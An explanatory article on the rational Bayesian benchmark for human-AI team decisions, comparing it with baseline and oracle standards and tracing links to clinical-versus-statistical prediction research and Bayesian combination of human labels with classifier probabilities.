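# The rational Bayesian benchmark for decisions made by people with AI

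## What should a human-AI decision be measured against?

The rational Bayesian benchmark is the best average result that a decision-maker could reach by making perfect use of the information available at the moment of decision. Researchers apply it to decisions that people make with help from AI, such as a radiologist reading a scan alongside a program's output or a judge setting bail with a risk score. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. "Rational" refers to an idealised decision-maker who applies the formula without error and then picks the option with the highest expected value. The benchmark is an upper limit, and the gap between it and a real team's average result is how much better the team could have done.

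A person and an AI system nearly always judge the same case, and their two judgments must lead to one decision. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three workflows. Under assistance, the person sees the AI's output and decides. Under combination, a formula merges the two judgments. Under delegation, a program sends each case to the person or to the AI. To tell whether any of these workflows is working, we can compare it with the better of the two parties working alone, an imaginary oracle that always knows which of them is right, or the rational benchmark. The choice of comparison can determine whether a team looks successful or disappointing.

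### Signals, payoffs and probabilities

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains the decision theory with the example of someone deciding each winter evening whether to salt a parking lot. The payoff, meaning the points gained or lost for each combination of action and weather, is −100 for leaving the lot unsalted on a freezing night, −10 for salting it on a mild night, and 0 for the other two combinations. The forecast low is always 5°C, but the forecast's uncertainty varies, so the chance of frost is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, with all four equally common.

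A signal is anything observable before the decision that bears on the right answer. Here, the signal is the uncertainty of tonight's forecast. Before seeing it, the manager of the lot has only the prior, which is the average of the four chances, just under 8%. After seeing it, the manager has a revised probability, called the posterior.

Salting is the better choice once the chance of frost exceeds one in eleven. A manager who knows only the prior should therefore never salt, and loses an average of 7.96 points a night. A manager who also reads the forecast should salt on the two riskier kinds of night, and loses an average of 5.69. No use of the forecast can bring the loss below that, so 5.69 is the rational benchmark for the problem. A manager who knew the next morning's temperature would lose nothing.

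On the riskiest nights, salting is the right decision even though the salt turns out to be needless 84 times in 100. An observer who judged the manager by the weather that followed would count most of these decisions as errors. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experimenter should likewise not fault someone for carrying an umbrella on a day that stayed dry if carrying it was the best response to the forecast. They add that participants need enough information to work out the best response. They found that only 10 of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings had supplied it.

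When a person works with an AI, the signals are the features of the case, the person's answer (the label), the person's stated confidence, and the AI's answer or probability. The payoff is often one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so average payoff equals accuracy.

A judge is well calibrated when stated confidence matches actual frequency. In the version that Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) use in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, when a calibrated forecaster gives many cases a probability of 70%, the event occurs in 70% of them. Calibrated confidence can still be uninformative, as when a person who is right 75% of the time says "75% sure" on every case. A person who says 90% on half the cases and 60% on the other half, and is right at those rates, is equally accurate and also calibrated, but a listener can tell which of their judgments are more likely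 to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues formalize this by treating calibration as relative to some way of grouping cases. The finer the grouping, the closer the stated probability comes to the true one.

Conditional independence is the assumption that, given the true answer, knowing one party's judgment doesn't help predict the other's. If a patient has no fracture and the AI wrongly reports one, the radiologist must be no more likely to report one than if the AI had been correct. Keeping the two from seeing each other's answers helps but cannot guarantee independence, because the same blurred image may mislead both.

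### The better party, the oracle and the benchmark

The lowest of the three standards is the rational baseline, the payoff from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is higher. A team that beats it has achieved complementarity. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this synergy and report finding it in three of seven clinical studies. In one of the three, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from 504 video clips, first unaided and then with an AI tool. They were right 77% of the time unaided and 80% with the tool's advice, while the tool alone was right 73% of the time.

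That is a gain of three points over the baseline. The oracle bound is the performance of a chooser who always knows which party is right, and so fails only when both are wrong. In the endoscopy study both were wrong in 1,371 of 10,580 judgments, so the oracle would be right 87% of the time. The endoscopists covered about a third of the distance from the baseline to the oracle. Whether that is good or poor depends on whether anything in the clips, the doctors' hesitation or the tool's output gave a clue about who was right in the remaining cases, which the oracle bound does not take into account.

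The rational benchmark is the expected payoff of a decision-maker who knows how signals and outcomes are jointly distributed and makes the best choice given the signals. Such a decision-maker may know that the AI is right 65% of the time when it reports low confidence, but not whether it is right about a particular patient. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied this benchmark to AI advice in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Their ideal decision-maker chooses between the person's recommendation and the AI's, and they call the gain over the baseline the value of rational complementation.

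The benchmark can never fall below the baseline, because the ideal decision-maker can ignore every signal and follow the better party. It also can't exceed the oracle bound, as long as the decision consists of picking one of the two answers. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves this upper limit for chains of any number of people and AI systems. A real person can occasionally exceed it by rejecting both answers. The endoscopists did so correctly in 245 of the cases where they and the tool had both been wrong, but in another 173 cases they abandoned an answer that both had got right. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), which analyzes pairs of language models, treats such corrections as negligible in practice. Under that assumption, choosing between two models' answers can improve on one model's accuracy by at most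 the share of cases in which that model is wrong and the other is right.

### Knowledge that nobody has at decision time

To match the oracle, a decision-maker would need to know the correct answer in every case. The signals sometimes nearly determine that answer but often do not, and the oracle bound is the same however informative they are.

Suppose an AI answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its partner answers by flipping a coin. The coin is right on half of the questions the AI gets wrong, so the oracle bound for the pair is 90%. The ten points of apparent room for improvement come from a partner that knows nothing. The rational benchmark stays at 80%, because a rational decision-maker would never follow the coin over the AI.

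Researchers who combine classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) meet the same problem. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) describes a pool of five simple classifiers on a two-category problem. The best scored 53.5% and the rest about 50%, yet the oracle for the pool scored 99.5%. At least one of five independent coin tosses would be right 97% of the time. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) paired its oracle with a second measure because a classifier that picks the right label by luck inflates the oracle's score. The oracle's advantage can be just as hard to capture with capable judges. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the oracle scored 8.9 points above the AI alone, but routing questions by confidence gained only 0.4 points.

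Ferrario nevertheless defends the oracle, at least for high-stakes work such as diagnosis, triage and judicial decisions, and objects to comparing averages. If, on every case, at least one of two judges is exactly right, the better judge can still have an average loss of 2. A team that loses 1 on every case would then beat both averages and count as complementary by the usual definition, even though one of the judges gave a better answer on every case. Ferrario therefore defines complementarity as beating the oracle, which means that even perfect choices between the two answers can't achieve it.

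The example shows that the baseline is too easy, but not that the oracle should replace it. The argument for the oracle assumes that somebody could have told which of the available answers was right. When the signals make that possible, the rational benchmark equals the oracle and also reveals the team's failure. If the signals are not good enough, a wrong choice that harms a patient reflects the limits of the evidence, and retraining the hospital's doctors would not fix the problem. The oracle is still useful as an upper bound on how much decisions could improve with better information about who is right.

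### One example in full

Suppose a person and an AI each answer a series of yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally likely. The person is sure on half the questions and unsure on the other half, and is right 90% of the time when sure and 60% when unsure, or 75% overall. The AI is also sure on half the questions, and is right 95% of the time when sure and 65% when unsure, or 80% overall. Each is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no, and the person's errors and confidence are independent of the AI's.

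The baseline is 80%, the AI's accuracy on its own. The oracle is wrong only when the human and the AI are both wrong, which happens in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of cases, so the oracle bound is 95%.

Now suppose a decision-maker sees only the AI's label and the person's. Out of 100 cases, both are right in 60, the AI alone in 20, the person alone in 15, and neither in 5. When the two agree, the shared answer is right in 60 of 65 cases, so there is no reason to depart from it. When they disagree, the AI is right in 20 of 35. The best rule is therefore to follow the AI every time, which gives 80% accuracy. The person's label is right 75% of the time, but seeing it doesn't make the decisions more accurate. It only shows which of them are less certain.

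If the decision-maker also sees how confident each party is, four situations arise, each in a quarter of the cases. The best rule in each is to follow the more reliable source.

| Person | AI | Follow | Best rule is right | Oracle is right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure (90%) | Sure (95%) | AI | 95% | 99.5% | 4.5 |
| Sure (90%) | Unsure (65%) | Person | 90% | 96.5% | 6.5 |
| Unsure (60%) | Sure (95%) | AI | 95% | 98% | 3 |
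| Unsure (60%) | Unsure (65%) | AI | 65% | 86% | 21 |
| All cases | | | 86.25% | 95% | 8.75 |

The rational benchmark with confidence visible is 86.25%. This is 6.25 percentage points above the AI alone, out of a 15-point gap between the AI alone and the oracle. The whole gain comes from the quarter of cases in which the person is sure and the AI is not, where following the person instead of the AI adds 25 points.

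The other 8.75 points are the information loss, the gap between the oracle bound and the rational benchmark. No decision rule using the same signals can recover it. (Wu and colleagues use the same term for the information that one chart omits and a better chart would display.) About 60% of the loss arises where both parties are unsure. At least one of them is right in 86% of those cases, but the signals give little indication of which one. When they disagree in those cases, the AI is right about 55% of the time.

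Suppose a real team in this situation scores 82.5%. It has beaten the baseline, so it has achieved complementarity. Its 2.5-point gain is only a sixth of the gap between the baseline and the oracle, but it is 40% of the 6.25 points between the baseline and the benchmark, which is the most anyone could have gained with the available signals. Training or a better display might recover the remaining 3.75 points, which Guo and colleagues divide into those lost by following the AI too often or too seldom overall and those lost by following it in the wrong cases. Gaining any of the 8.75 points between the benchmark and the oracle would take new signals.

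The example also shows a flaw in a common standard for judging people's reliance on AI. Researchers often say that a person relies on an AI appropriately when the person accepts its advice if it is right and rejects it if it is wrong. Meeting this standard would require behaving like the oracle, and Guo and colleagues argue that it confuses beliefs about how reliable the AI is with the choice made on a particular case. By this standard, even the ideal decision-maker in the table, who cannot be improved upon, relies on the AI both too much and too little. In about 7 cases out of 100, the best rule follows the AI when the AI is wrong and the person is right, which counts as over-reliance. In between 1 and 2 cases out of 100, it follows the person when only the AI is right, which counts as under-reliance.

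### What the benchmark takes as given

The 86.25% figure assumes that the two parties are independent, and calibration alone does not guarantee it. Suppose each stated confidence is as accurate overall as before, but the person's sure answers are right every time when the AI is also sure and only 80% of the time when it is not. Suppose also that the AI's unsure answers are right 85% of the time when the person is sure and 45% when the person is not. Both parties are still calibrated, since 100 and 80 average to 90, and 85 and 45 average to 65. But the rule from the table is now right 78.75% of the time, less often than the AI alone. Someone who knew the pattern would follow the person whenever the two were equally sure and the AI otherwise, and would be right 85% of the time.

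Peng and colleagues prove more generally that any fixed rule for turning the parties' calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no answers does worse than the least accurate party in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same party. They argue that combining predictions can work given either independence or knowledge of how the parties' predictions and the outcomes are related. The benchmark's ideal decision-maker has that knowledge by definition, but a doctor in the first week with a new tool does not, so part of any shortfall from the benchmark may come from not having learned it yet.

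The benchmark also depends on which signals the analyst counts. In the original example, it is 80% with labels alone. If the analyst adds only the person's confidence, the best rule is to follow the person when they are sure and the AI otherwise, which gives 85%. Adding only the AI's confidence also gives 85%. Adding both gives 86.25%, so the first confidence signal raises the benchmark by 5 points and the second by only 1.25. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call the gain from adding a signal to those already counted its marginal value, and note that it can be far smaller or far larger than the signal's value alone. It is never negative for an ideal decision-maker, who can ignore a signal that doesn't help. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) write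 the benchmark as a function of a chosen set of signals, which in the standard case contains the features of the instance, the person's initial decision and the AI's prediction.

Two analysts can thus report different benchmarks for the same experiment without either having made a mistake. The problem is greatest when people have information that nobody records. A physician may notice that a patient looks exhausted, which may affect both the diagnosis and the decision to overrule the AI. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a program that assigns cases to a person or an AI without access to such information will probably fall short in a way that more data of the same kind cannot fix. An analyst who leaves the physician's observation out of the signals sets the benchmark too low, and a good physician may exceed it.

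## What did earlier research on clinical and statistical prediction establish?

A physician who notices that a patient looks exhausted has information that is not in any record. Psychologists were debating the value of such private knowledge long before the question arose about AI. The debate took its modern form in 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared the forecasts of trained clinicians with the output of simple formulas.

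Clinical and statistical prediction differ in how they combine information. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes the clinical method as human judgment based on informal contemplation and sometimes discussion with colleagues. The mechanical method, which other writers call statistical or actuarial, uses a fixed procedure such as an equation. Both can use the same information, including test results, life history and interviewers' ratings, so a formula can include a person's impressions as numbers.

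Parole is a typical subject of this research. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how Pennsylvania's parole board considers offenders with maximum terms of two years or more once they have served half of the maximum. Someone then has to judge how each offender is likely to behave after release. An official might make a clinical prediction by reading the file and interviewing the prisoner, while a statistical prediction might be based on the records of earlier parolees with similar histories.

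In the 1940s many psychologists doubted that statistical prediction was legitimate. Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, thought it was a fallacy to conclude that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. In Bayesian terms, 80% is the correct posterior for a forecaster whose only signal is that the delinquent comes from a broken home. The forecaster may need to revise it after learning more about the delinquent, but not merely because every delinquent is unique.

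### What the comparisons found

Meehl's book reviewed about 20 studies, and clinicians did not clearly outperform the mechanical method in any of them. In 1996, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 comparisons across a wide range of predictions and found that the mechanical method was almost always equal or superior. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable because it costs far less than a clinician's time.

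The advantage of statistical prediction is modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies on human health and behavior, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than clinical ones on average. Mechanical prediction substantially outperformed clinical prediction in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, published over 56 years. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in the most stringent subset of 48 effect sizes. Guo and colleagues cite both meta-analyses, along with Meehl's book, in their work on the information that people and AI each hold.

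Formulas do not always predict better than clinicians. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 observational studies that compared physicians with scoring systems during a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. The physicians were better at distinguishing patients who would die from those who would survive. Their diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of that ability, was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08). Neither was more than moderately accurate. Physicians at the bedside can usually see the measurements used in the score and much else about the patient, which may explain the difference.

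These averages all compare clinical prediction with statistical prediction. They don't show whether clinicians and a formula together would predict better than the formula alone, because whichever is less accurate overall may still have information that the other lacks.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave the standard example of when a person should overrule an equation. Suppose an equation predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on the professor's age, academic field and personality scores. Someone then learns that the professor broke a leg this morning. Broken legs are too rare in the data behind the equation to be included in it, but anyone who knows what a broken leg is can tell that the professor probably won't go.

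Campagner and colleagues formalize the idea. Their "Meehl's Postulate" holds when the algorithm is better than the person both at detecting a disease and at ruling it out. Their broken leg condition holds when the person is still right in some of the cases the algorithm gets wrong, both among the sick and among the healthy. Both conditions can hold at once, so a person who is worse on average at both tasks can still be useful.

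The formal condition is very weak, however. Even a partner who flips a coin meets it, since the coin is sometimes right when the algorithm is wrong. Unlike the coin flipper, the person in Meehl's story who hears about the leg can tell that the equation should be set aside in this case.

The difference matters because a clinician who is free to overrule a formula may see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. On yes-or-no questions, overruling improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician overrules. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases and a clinician overrules it in 12. If the formula was wrong in 3 of those 12 cases and right in the other 9, accuracy falls from 80% to 74%.

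### The lens model equation

To find out how much a judge knows that a formula does not, researchers divided the judge's accuracy into parts using the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. In this model, a person cannot see the thing to be judged, such as a stranger's intelligence or tomorrow's weather, and sees only cues (this literature's word for recorded signals) that are related to it. The true answer and the person's judgment each have a relationship to the cues, and the judgment is accurate to the extent that the two relationships agree.

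A researcher makes this precise by fitting two linear regressions, which are formulas that predict a number from a weighted sum of the cues. The first predicts the true answers and the second predicts the judge's answers. The lens model equation, in the form that Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, then expresses the judge's accuracy as

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

Every term except the square roots is a correlation, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives real values. Goldberg analyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who each rated the personality test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. The cues were the 11 scores in each profile.

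| Term | Meaning | Typical psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Achievement: how closely the judgments track the truth | 0.28 |
| G | Matching: how closely the predictions of the two formulas agree | 0.68 |
| R_e | Predictability: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks the truth | 0.46 |
| R_s | Consistency: how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judgments | 0.77 |
| C | Correlation between what the first formula misses in the truth and what the second misses in the judgments | 0.08 |

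The first product is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.241, and the second is 0.08 × 0.888 × 0.638 = 0.045. Their sum is 0.286, which differs from the observed 0.28 only because of rounding and averaging across the 29 psychologists.

R_e is a precursor of the rational benchmark. It is the best score possible using only a weighted sum of the recorded cues. A psychologist who applied the ideal weights with perfect consistency, and had no other knowledge, would score 0.46. The typical psychologist scored lower because they used the wrong weights (G) and applied them inconsistently (R_s), though C made up a little of the difference.

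C determines whether a person can add anything to the best linear formula. Suppose we add the psychologist's rating to the formula as an extra cue. The part of the rating that the 11 scores account for is redundant, because the formula already uses those scores with the best possible weights. Only the remainder can help, and it helps to the extent that it correlates with the formula's errors. That correlation is C. The formula alone accounts for a share R_e² of the variation in the true answers, and adding the rating raises that share to R_e² + C²(1 − R_e²). If C is zero, the rating adds nothing, however accurate it is alone.

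With Goldberg's values, adding the rating to the formula would raise the share of variance explained from 0.212 to 0.217, and the correlation with the truth from 0.46 to about 0.465. If C were 0.5, the correlation would rise to 0.64. The derivation assumes that the formula has the ideal weights. If an analyst estimated the weights from only a few dozen cases, a judge who weighted the cues sensibly could improve the formula even if C were zero.

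*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gives two reasons why C can differ from zero. The judge may use information that the analyst left out, or may use the recorded cues in a nonlinear way, for instance by treating a high score as alarming only when another is low. The difference matters to anyone looking for a better formula, because a more flexible program could learn a nonlinear pattern from the same cues but not a fact that nobody recorded.

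Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper pooled lens model statistics from 259 task environments in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments. The average C was only 0.05, though it ranged from −0.11 to 1. The average was low partly because many experiments gave participants a complete list of cues, so they had no private information, and partly because Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero where a paper reported no value for C. C was larger when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves (0.13) than when an experimenter supplied them (0.03), and larger for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03).

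Even the experts' figure would raise the explained share of variation only from about 0.55 to 0.56, at their average R_e of 0.74. Because the gain grows with the square of C, most of the benefit of combining will come from a few tasks in which people know a great deal that the formula omits.

### A model of the judge that beats the judge

Goldberg's main interest was in situations where nobody has reliable records of outcomes, so that nobody can fit a formula to the truth. One of his examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who rates callers' risk from details such as sex, education, past suicide attempts and access to a weapon, and learns only now and then what happened to them. He proposed fitting a formula to the psychologist's own ratings and then using the formula in the psychologist's place. Later writers called this judgmental bootstrapping. (It has nothing to do with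 the statistical resampling method of the same name.)

A regression model of a judge's ratings can be more accurate than the judge, even though it is built without any correct answers. This is because human ratings are noisy. People get tired, bored, ill and distracted, and they rate the same case differently on different days. These variations are unrelated to the truth, so they can only lower accuracy. The regression keeps the judge's typical weighting of the cues and drops the rest.

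Replacing the judge with the formula sets R_s to 1 in the lens model equation, which removes the second product and leaves G × R_e. For the typical psychologist, this gives a correlation with the outcome of 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the psychologist's own judgments. Inconsistency lowered the psychologist's correlation by about 0.07, and valid knowledge outside the linear model raised it by about 0.045. The formula removes both effects, so it predicts better than the psychologist when the loss from inconsistency is larger than the gain from that knowledge.

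In Goldberg's data, the models were more accurate than the typical psychologist in five of the seven groups of patients, and the most accurate model (0.43) beat the most accurate psychologist (0.39). Goldberg also built the models from a small set of profiles and tested them on new ones, to check that they weren't merely fitting the cases at hand. They were still generally more accurate than the psychologists.

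When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average scored 0.35, well above the typical individual. A model of the averaged judge scored slightly lower, at 0.33. This exception supports the explanation that a model of a judge helps by removing noise. Individual fluctuations largely cancel in an average, so the model had little noise left to remove, and most of what it removed was valid judgment.

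Robyn Dawes took the argument further in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), which presented evidence that even improper linear models outperform clinical intuition at predicting a number from other numbers. A proper linear model has weights optimized against known outcomes. An improper model gets its weights another way, such as from intuition, from a simulation of a judge, or by setting them all equal. In Goldberg's data, a formula that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others, with no further weighting, reached 0.44, compared with 0.46 for the optimal weights. People's knowledge of which cues matter, and in which direction, appears to be much more useful than their ability to combine them.

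Karelaia and Hogarth found the same pattern across their collection. Judges' average achievement was 0.55, and the average for models of the judges was 0.64. The models did better on average in every category of task and judge that they tabulated, but by only 0.01 for experts, who had the most knowledge outside the linear model. The figures for the models are estimates from the equation, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only a test on new cases can establish how well a model of a judge performs. The version published the next year, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), draws on 249 environments from 86 papers and again describes fairly high achievement on average.

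A correlation also ignores the relative cost of different errors, which the rational benchmark includes. Karelaia and Hogarth note that their statistics in effect treat errors in either direction as equally bad. In the parking lot example, leaving the lot unsalted on a freezing night costs ten times as much as salting it needlessly, so a judge with a higher correlation could still make costlier decisions.

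### Combining in the head and combining by formula

A person can look at a model's output and form a single judgment, or a fixed rule can merge the person's separate judgment with the model's. The first method corresponds to the assistance workflow for AI, and the second to the combination workflow.

Economic forecasters have long run a statistical model and then adjusted the result using their own judgment. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston article, compared the records of four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models with those of three models that ran without adjustment. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate. Adjusted forecasts also tended to be more accurate than the unadjusted output of the same model, although both findings had significant exceptions.

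The result looks inconsistent with Meehl's, but most of the clinicians had much the same facts as the formula, and formulas are better at combining them. An economic forecaster may know of a strike or a new tax that the model's equations do not contain. This is the broken-leg case, and such cases are common in economics. Newer experiments test how well people weigh an AI's advice in their heads.

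People have to learn how the signals relate to the outcome, and the older research suggests that they learn this poorly from experience alone. Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first and last rounds of learning experiments that ran for about 100 trials on average. Participants improved, but after adjusting for starting performance and task features, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling participants the right answer after each judgment helped. Telling them how the signals were related to the outcome did help them apply suitable weights more consistently. A clinic may therefore help its staff use a prediction tool better by publishing the tool's error rates for different kinds of patient than by letting staff discover them case by case.

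Combining by formula avoids the need for such learning. Blattberg and Hoch tried it in five business forecasting situations in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990). In all five, a combination of model and manager beat either one alone, which research on AI calls complementarity. On average, the combination raised R², the share of variation that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09 over the better of the two, an improvement of 16%.

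These figures imply that the better single input had an R² of about 0.56. When that input was the model, a gain of 0.09 in R² corresponds to a C of roughly 0.45, more than five times the value for Goldberg's psychologists. The managers evidently knew a good deal about their markets that was not in the database. Researchers can now test directly whether today's experts have comparable knowledge that an AI lacks.

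Blattberg and Hoch also assessed giving the model and the manager 50% of the weight each, a rule that needs no fitting. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size and the errors are unrelated, their average has half the mean squared error of either one. If the errors are unrelated but the manager's typical error is 1.5 times the model's, the average still has a mean squared error 19% lower than the model's. Once the manager's typical error exceeds about 1.7 times the model's, the model alone is more accurate than the average. This threshold is lower if the two tend to err in the same direction.

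Fifty-fifty is a sensible choice for a firm that has no record of how accurate its managers are, for much the same reason that equal weights served Dawes well. But the rule gives every manager the same weight on every forecast, whether or not the manager knows about the strike. A rational decision-maker would vary the weights with every signal of who is likely to be right. The rule also needs two numbers on the same scale. If a radiologist reports a fracture and a program puts the chance of one at 30%, someone has to work out how probable a fracture is given the radiologist's report before the two can be averaged.

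## How is a person's label combined with a classifier's probabilities?

Suppose the radiologist reports a fracture in 90% of the patients who have one and in 10% of those who do not. A report of a fracture is then nine times as likely if the bone is broken as if it is intact. The program's 30% is equivalent to odds of 3 to 7. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by nine, rather than averaging the two judgments, to give 27 to 7, or a 79% chance of a fracture.

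*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) extends this calculation to questions with many possible answers, such as which of ten kinds of object a photograph shows. Its method takes one label from a person and a probability for each answer from a classifier, and returns a revised probability for each answer. It leaves out the person's confidence because people find it hard to judge and slow to report.

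### Deriving the formula

Write y for the true answer, h for the person's label and m for the classifier's list of probabilities. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | h, m) ∝ p(h | y, m) × p(y | m)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". We compute the right-hand side for every possible answer, then divide each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

The factor p(h | y, m) is hard to estimate. It is the chance that the person would give this label if the true answer were y and the classifier had produced exactly this list of probabilities. A classifier can produce endlessly many lists, and nobody could observe the person's behavior for each. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore assume conditional independence. The factor shrinks to p(h | y), and the formula becomes

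p(y = j | h = i, m) = φ_ij m_j / Σ_k φ_ik m_k

Here m_j is the classifier's probability for answer j, and φ_ij is the probability that the person gives label i when the true answer is j. The φ values form the person's confusion matrix, which might look like this for someone who sorts photographs of three animals.

| True animal | Person says bear | Person says dog | Person says cat |
|---|---|---|---|
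| Bear | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Cat | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Suppose the classifier gives bear 0.6, dog 0.3 and cat 0.1, and the person says dog. The calculation uses only the "says dog" column.

| Animal | Classifier's probability | Chance the person says dog | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.25 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.255 | 0.72 |
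| Cat | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.355 | 1.00 |

The classifier favored bear, but the combined answer is dog, with a probability of 72%. If the person had said bear, the probability of bear would have risen from 60% to 93%.

The classifier's probabilities can outweigh the person's label. This person is 5.7 times as likely to say "dog" when looking at a dog as when looking at a bear (0.85 ÷ 0.15). Bear therefore remains more probable than dog after the two are combined if the classifier's probability for bear is more than 5.7 times its probability for dog. Kerrigan and colleagues give a real example in which a person mistook a bear for a dog. The classifier's corrected probability for bear was 78%, and the combined probability was still 74%.

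The matrix has to give the chance of each label given the truth. The chance of each truth given the label, such as "when this person says dog, it is a dog 80% of the time", depends partly on how common dogs are among the photographs. The classifier's probabilities already reflect how common dogs are, so multiplying them by that figure would count that fact twice.

If conditional independence holds and the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the combined probabilities are those the ideal decision-maker would hold after seeing the person's label and the classifier's probabilities. Picking the most probable answer then reaches the rational benchmark for these two signals.

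### Calibrating the classifier

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so answers with a raw output of 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the time. Kerrigan and colleagues correct this with temperature scaling. They raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to one. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them.

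Suppose the raw output in the example had been bear 0.885, dog 0.111 and cat 0.004. A temperature of 3 turns these into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The order of the animals stays the same, so the correction never changes the classifier's own answer or its accuracy. But it can change the combined answer, because an overconfident classifier's answer overrides the person's too often. With the raw figures the formula gives bear 58% and dog 41%, and with the corrected ones it gives dog 72%.

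### Why two labels are not enough

If the classifier reports only its top answer, a vote with fixed weights between it and a person can never be more accurate than the better of the two, as Kerrigan and colleagues point out. When the two agree, the vote returns their shared answer, and when they disagree, the one with the greater weight always wins, so the result always matches that party's answer. A third voter would change this, because two voters with small weights can outvote one with a large weight.

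With confusion matrices for both the person and the classifier, a label's weight can depend on which label it is. Someone who is reliable about dogs but not about cats gets more weight when they say "dog". But every "dog" from the same source still gets the same weight, whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. The classifier's probabilities vary from one photograph to the next, so they show when it should get more weight than the person.

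For a yes-or-no question on which the person is equally accurate whichever answer is true, the formula gives the classifier's answer when the classifier's confidence is higher than the person's accuracy, and the person's answer otherwise. This rule reaches the 85% benchmark in the earlier example, where the person was right 75% of the time and the AI was right 95% of the time when sure and 65% when unsure.

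Kerrigan and colleagues generalize this using confidence ratios. For a case whose correct answer is y, the classifier's ratio is m_y / (1 − m_y), where m_y is the probability it gave to y. If the person labels the case h, their ratio is φ_hy / (1 − φ_hy), where φ_hy is the probability that they give label h when the correct answer is y. Kerrigan and colleagues prove that the combination's accuracy is at least the probability that the product of the two ratios is 1 or more, and equals that probability for yes-or-no questions.

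In the 75% example, the person's ratio is 3 when the person is right and 1/3 when wrong. The combination is right when the product of the person's ratio and the AI's ratio exceeds 1. If the AI is sure and right, its ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, so the product is 19 × 1/3 = 6.3 even when the person is wrong. If the AI is unsure and wrong, its ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.54, and the product is 0.54 × 3 = 1.6 when the person is right. Overall, the product exceeds 1 in 85% of cases.

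The theorem's proof assumes a condition that its statement omits: the person's chance of giving the same label when any other answer is correct must be at most 1 − φ_hy. This is true of someone who is equally accurate on every answer and right more than half the time, but it can fail for someone who errs mostly in one direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, a classifier gives every patient a 20% risk, and a doctor diagnoses the disease in 90% of the sick and 50% of the healthy. The formula never predicts disease and is right 80% of the time, but the theorem's lower bound on its accuracy is 98%. The formula doesn't need the condition, because it uses the actual entries of the matrix.

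According to the theorem, two equally accurate classifiers can produce different error rates when combined with the same person's labels. Kerrigan and colleagues demonstrated this by changing only a network's temperature, which left its answers the same. The combination's error rate approached the person's when the network was very underconfident, and the network's when it was very overconfident. The combination had a lower error rate when the network was calibrated than at either extreme.

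### Estimating the numbers from a few cases

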